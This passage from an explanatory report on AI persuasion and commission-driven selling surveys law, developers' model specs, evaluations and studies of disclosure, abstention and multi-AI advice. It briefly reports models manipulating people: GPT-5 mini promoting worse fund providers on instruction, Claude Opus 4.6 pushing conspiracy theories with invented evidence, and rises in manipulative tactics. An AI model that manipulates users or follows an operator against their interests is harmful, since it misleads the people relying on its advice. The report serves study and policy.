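British consumer law also covers misleading omissions. Since the end of 2012, UK financial rules have generally barred advisers from taking commission on investments they personally recommend to ordinary savers. The ban is more promising than asking savers to allow for bias, because it changes the adviser's incentive. But it applies only if a chatbot's reply counts as regulated advice, so a firm that wants the commission has a good reason to present its chatbot as just a source of information.

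Data-protection law limits how firms profile people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data and lets people object to profiling for direct marketing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta needed users' consent to personalise adverts with data about their activity outside its social network. Stricter rules apply to data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and a profile of someone's values may well reveal these.

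These rules work better for values a system infers than for values a person states. People can ask to see a stored profile and correct it, which would help someone wrongly recorded as indifferent to nature. It would help the saver less, because she told the chatbot what she cared about and it used that information a moment later. The GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions probably don't help her, because the chatbot only makes a recommendation and she decides. A separate proposal to change EU data-protection rules was still going through the legislature in late July 2026, according to the legal-technology site ComplexDiscovery.

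In online political advertising, the EU forbids profiling based on these sensitive kinds of data. Campaigns can target people only with data collected from them and with their explicit consent. This protects voters' privacy, but it may do little to weaken AI persuasion, which hardly depends on profiling the listener.

The US has no general equivalent of Article 5. Its Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The overpriced green fund could therefore be unfair in the US even though it would probably fall outside the EU's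 ban on manipulation.

Some states have added rules for particular chatbots. Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, which took effect in May 2025, comes closest to a ban on value-matched selling. With narrow exceptions, it bars companies from using what a person tells such a chatbot to choose or customise an advert. Companies can still show adverts if they clearly identify them as adverts. The law would protect someone who confides in a therapy chatbot, but not the saver.

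California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Neither law restricts how a companion may use a person's values to persuade them.

Telling users that a companion is artificial may also do little to change what keeps them talking to it. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes a month-long trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people used AI systems that varied in how much they encouraged a relationship. Participants presumably knew they were talking to an AI, yet over time they sought more of its company while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood immediately but brought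 no lasting psychological or social benefit.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers can write rules for ordinary conversations that no regulator would have time to examine. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". On sycophancy, *Enterprise Sycophancy* quotes the February 2025 version, which said the assistant should push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists a ban on helping with the "targeted manipulation of political views" among the rules that users and developers could not override.

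OpenAI has kept revising the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company added a section called "No other objectives", under which a model should not pursue goals of its own, such as increasing OpenAI's revenue. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle a user's false or unsupported premises.

These rules mostly concern the agendas of the model and of OpenAI, whereas the saver's problem comes from the firm that uses the model and gives it instructions. Those instructions alone can be enough to cause the problem. For example, GPT-5 mini followed instructions to promote fund providers that it could otherwise identify as the worse choice.

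Anthropic deals with this more directly in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Firms that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not use it to manipulate users against the users' interests. Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should treat that as a sign that something is wrong. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery, and to encourage reliance only where the person would endorse it on reflection.

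The peatland pitch would fail that test of openness, because it would probably be less persuasive if the chatbot told the saver, "I mentioned peatland because you like nature and we earn a commission." But a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was very effective at promoting conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to and let it invent evidence.

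Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The framework could lead the company to add safeguards before releasing such a model. It doesn't set rules for everyday replies, and a chatbot that sells index funds is far below the threshold.

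Five months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had done the opposite by removing persuasion from the four risks it rated under its Preparedness Framework before releasing a model. It had rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as borderline medium. OpenAI said it would instead deal with the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

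The decision was defensible by OpenAI's own criteria. The revised framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no persuasion experiment has shown harm near that scale. But the decision replaced a rating of a model's persuasive ability with a description of how the model should behave, and developers still need to know how persuasive a model is when someone gives it harmful instructions.

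### How developers test their rules

OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target, not a description of how its models already behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well the models meet it. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 parts of the document and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each model's reply from 1 to 7, counting only a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

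The improvement since GPT-4o is encouraging, though the older models were trained before parts of the current Spec existed. The overall score is also a poor measure of manipulation, because it combines everything from following instructions to writing style. The test conversations were simple and weren't designed to trick the models. A test of the saver's case would have a firm instruct the model to sell one fund when the user's values favour the other.

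Anthropic publishes results from automated audits, in which one model plays a user and another checks Claude's behaviour for problems such as sycophancy. Gausen finds automated tests useful because developers can run them regularly, but points out that they cover only the AI's side of the conversation. How much a message influences someone also depends on what they already believe, how long they talk to the AI and where they encounter it. Gausen therefore argues for randomised trials with people. In DeepMind's trials of Gemini 3 Pro, a large rise in manipulative tactics hardly changed the AI's influence on people, which shows why both kinds of test are needed.

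### Do labels and disclosures reduce influence?

Since 2 August 2026, providers in the EU have generally had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They also have to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

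Labelling a message as AI-written can stop readers from believing a human wrote it, but it probably won't make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The messages changed views by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Cheng and colleagues found the same result when they varied whether people thought advice about a conflict came from a human or an AI.

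Disclosing that a message was tailored seems more relevant, since it tells people why the message might appeal to them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a 2025 paper by Carrella and colleagues, reports that result for political adverts matched to people's personalities. The small headset study also found no clear sign that disclosure weakened the chatbot's effect on opinions.

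Disclosing a motive did no better in the fund experiment, but investors couldn't learn from that warning which provider would earn the bank its bonus. In the accuracy model, a vague warning can at best make people more reluctant to accept any advice, good or bad. A useful warning would help them reject bad advice specifically.

The saver's chatbot could replace "this reply may be personalised" with "We earn a commission on the broad fund and nothing on the green one. The broad fund owns oil companies." She would then know which fund the advice may be biased towards and what to check. Researchers could test this kind of disclosure by repeating the fund experiment and telling some investors which provider pays the bank.

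Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's mind. People may have a right to know how a company is trying to influence them, and a public statement about commissions gives regulators and journalists something to check. But a company shouldn't use disclosure to excuse a pitch it knows will still mislead people.

### Asking first and staying silent

An AI can ask for a person's view before giving its own. Anthropic's farming trial gave only weak support for this approach, because the analysts themselves chose whether to share their views first.

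*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing its advice, while others had to request the advice or wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But the most effective designs were also the least popular, which may discourage companies from using them.

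An AI can also abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about funds for a saver. It is right on 90% of the 60 easy ones and half of the 40 hard ones, while she alone would be right 70% of the time on both. If she blindly accepts 80% of its answers and answers the rest herself, she gets about 73 questions right. If the chatbot abstains on the hard ones, she gets about 80 right, because she is better at those than it is.

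This works only if people keep listening to the advice the AI still gives. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

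One group got advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and twice saw the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation for a good option they had not picked. The table shows how often people switched to it.

| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
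|---|---|---|
| Highest (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. When the AI sometimes gave no advice, the self-described experts found the task less mentally demanding and seem not to have tired of the advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose slightly when it sometimes didn't. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy made no clear difference.

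Another possible explanation is that the AI may have annoyed people who were confident in their answers. While it was silent for one group, it told the other to switch to an alternative good option, even if they had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but the group was small.

The experiment also can't show whether abstention protects people from bad advice, because all the advice was good and the AI abstained at random. Greater acceptance of advice is an improvement only under those conditions. If the chatbot recommends funds for their commission, keeping confident savers receptive would make their decisions worse. An operator could also use abstention to sell its own funds, by having the chatbot decline to advise whenever someone asks about a rival's.

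### Consulting several AIs

A saver who distrusts one chatbot can ask others. If each chatbot is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time with three chatbots and 84% with five. The gain is smaller when chatbots make the same mistakes, as they often do, and the saver still has to decide what to do when the chatbots disagree.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three or five AIs on the three tasks from the study of adjusted explanations: guessing incomes, reoffending and interest in a second date. Each AI was a small prediction model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. In the part on panel size, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions, giving a first answer before seeing the advice. These first answers were right about 64% of the time.

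Advice from three AIs helped people more than advice from one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five AIs did not reliably help more than one on any task. When a panel of five split three to two, its advice didn't significantly improve people's answers.

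Agreement within the three-AI panel had a larger effect on what people did. For cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's, the table shows how often people accepted the majority's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Task | Panel | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agreed | 90% | 79% |
| Income | One disagreed | 46% | 40% |
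| Reoffending | All three agreed | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | One disagreed | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | All three agreed | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | One disagreed | 37% | 35% |

When one AI dissented, people were much less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to keep their own answer, and became only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so the cases that divided the AIs may also have differed in other ways. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't test whether asking people first helps.

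For the saver, who runs the chatbots matters more than how many she consults. If three firms all earn a commission on the broad fund, their agreement is almost no evidence that it suits her. One chatbot from an operator with no stake in her choice could help her more than all three, especially if she asks it for the best case against the fund the others recommended. She would still have to find such an operator, and its own claim to be independent wouldn't be enough.

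### Would strict limits block useful personalisation?

The simplest rule, a ban on AI systems using people's values at all, would stop the peatland pitch. It would also stop the chatbot that asks whether avoiding oil is worth £70 a year, and the decision aids that help patients choose a treatment that suits them. An adviser who didn't know savers' priorities would probably recommend the cheaper fund to all of them. Because chatbots can be very persuasive without a profile, the ban would remove much of the benefit of personalisation but leave most of the risk.

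Since August 2022, EU rules have required investment advisers to ask clients about their sustainability preferences and take the answers into account when recommending a product. This makes something close to decision alignment a legal duty. However, an adviser can ask the question and still favour whichever suitable fund pays the adviser more.

A better rule would let the recommendation depend on a person's values but not on the operator's payment. Regulators could enforce it by switching the commission between the funds and requiring the firm to explain any change in the recommendation. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, this rule would not require proof that any one customer had suffered significant harm.

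The rule would need some exceptions. A bank that sells only its own funds can't be expected to recommend a rival's, and customers may understand that when they open its app. But the rule could still require the bank to tell the saver when none of its funds fits what she asked for. The test would also miss a chatbot that recommended the same unsuitable fund regardless of who paid. Regulators would therefore need to vary the customers' values as well and check that the advice changed when it should.
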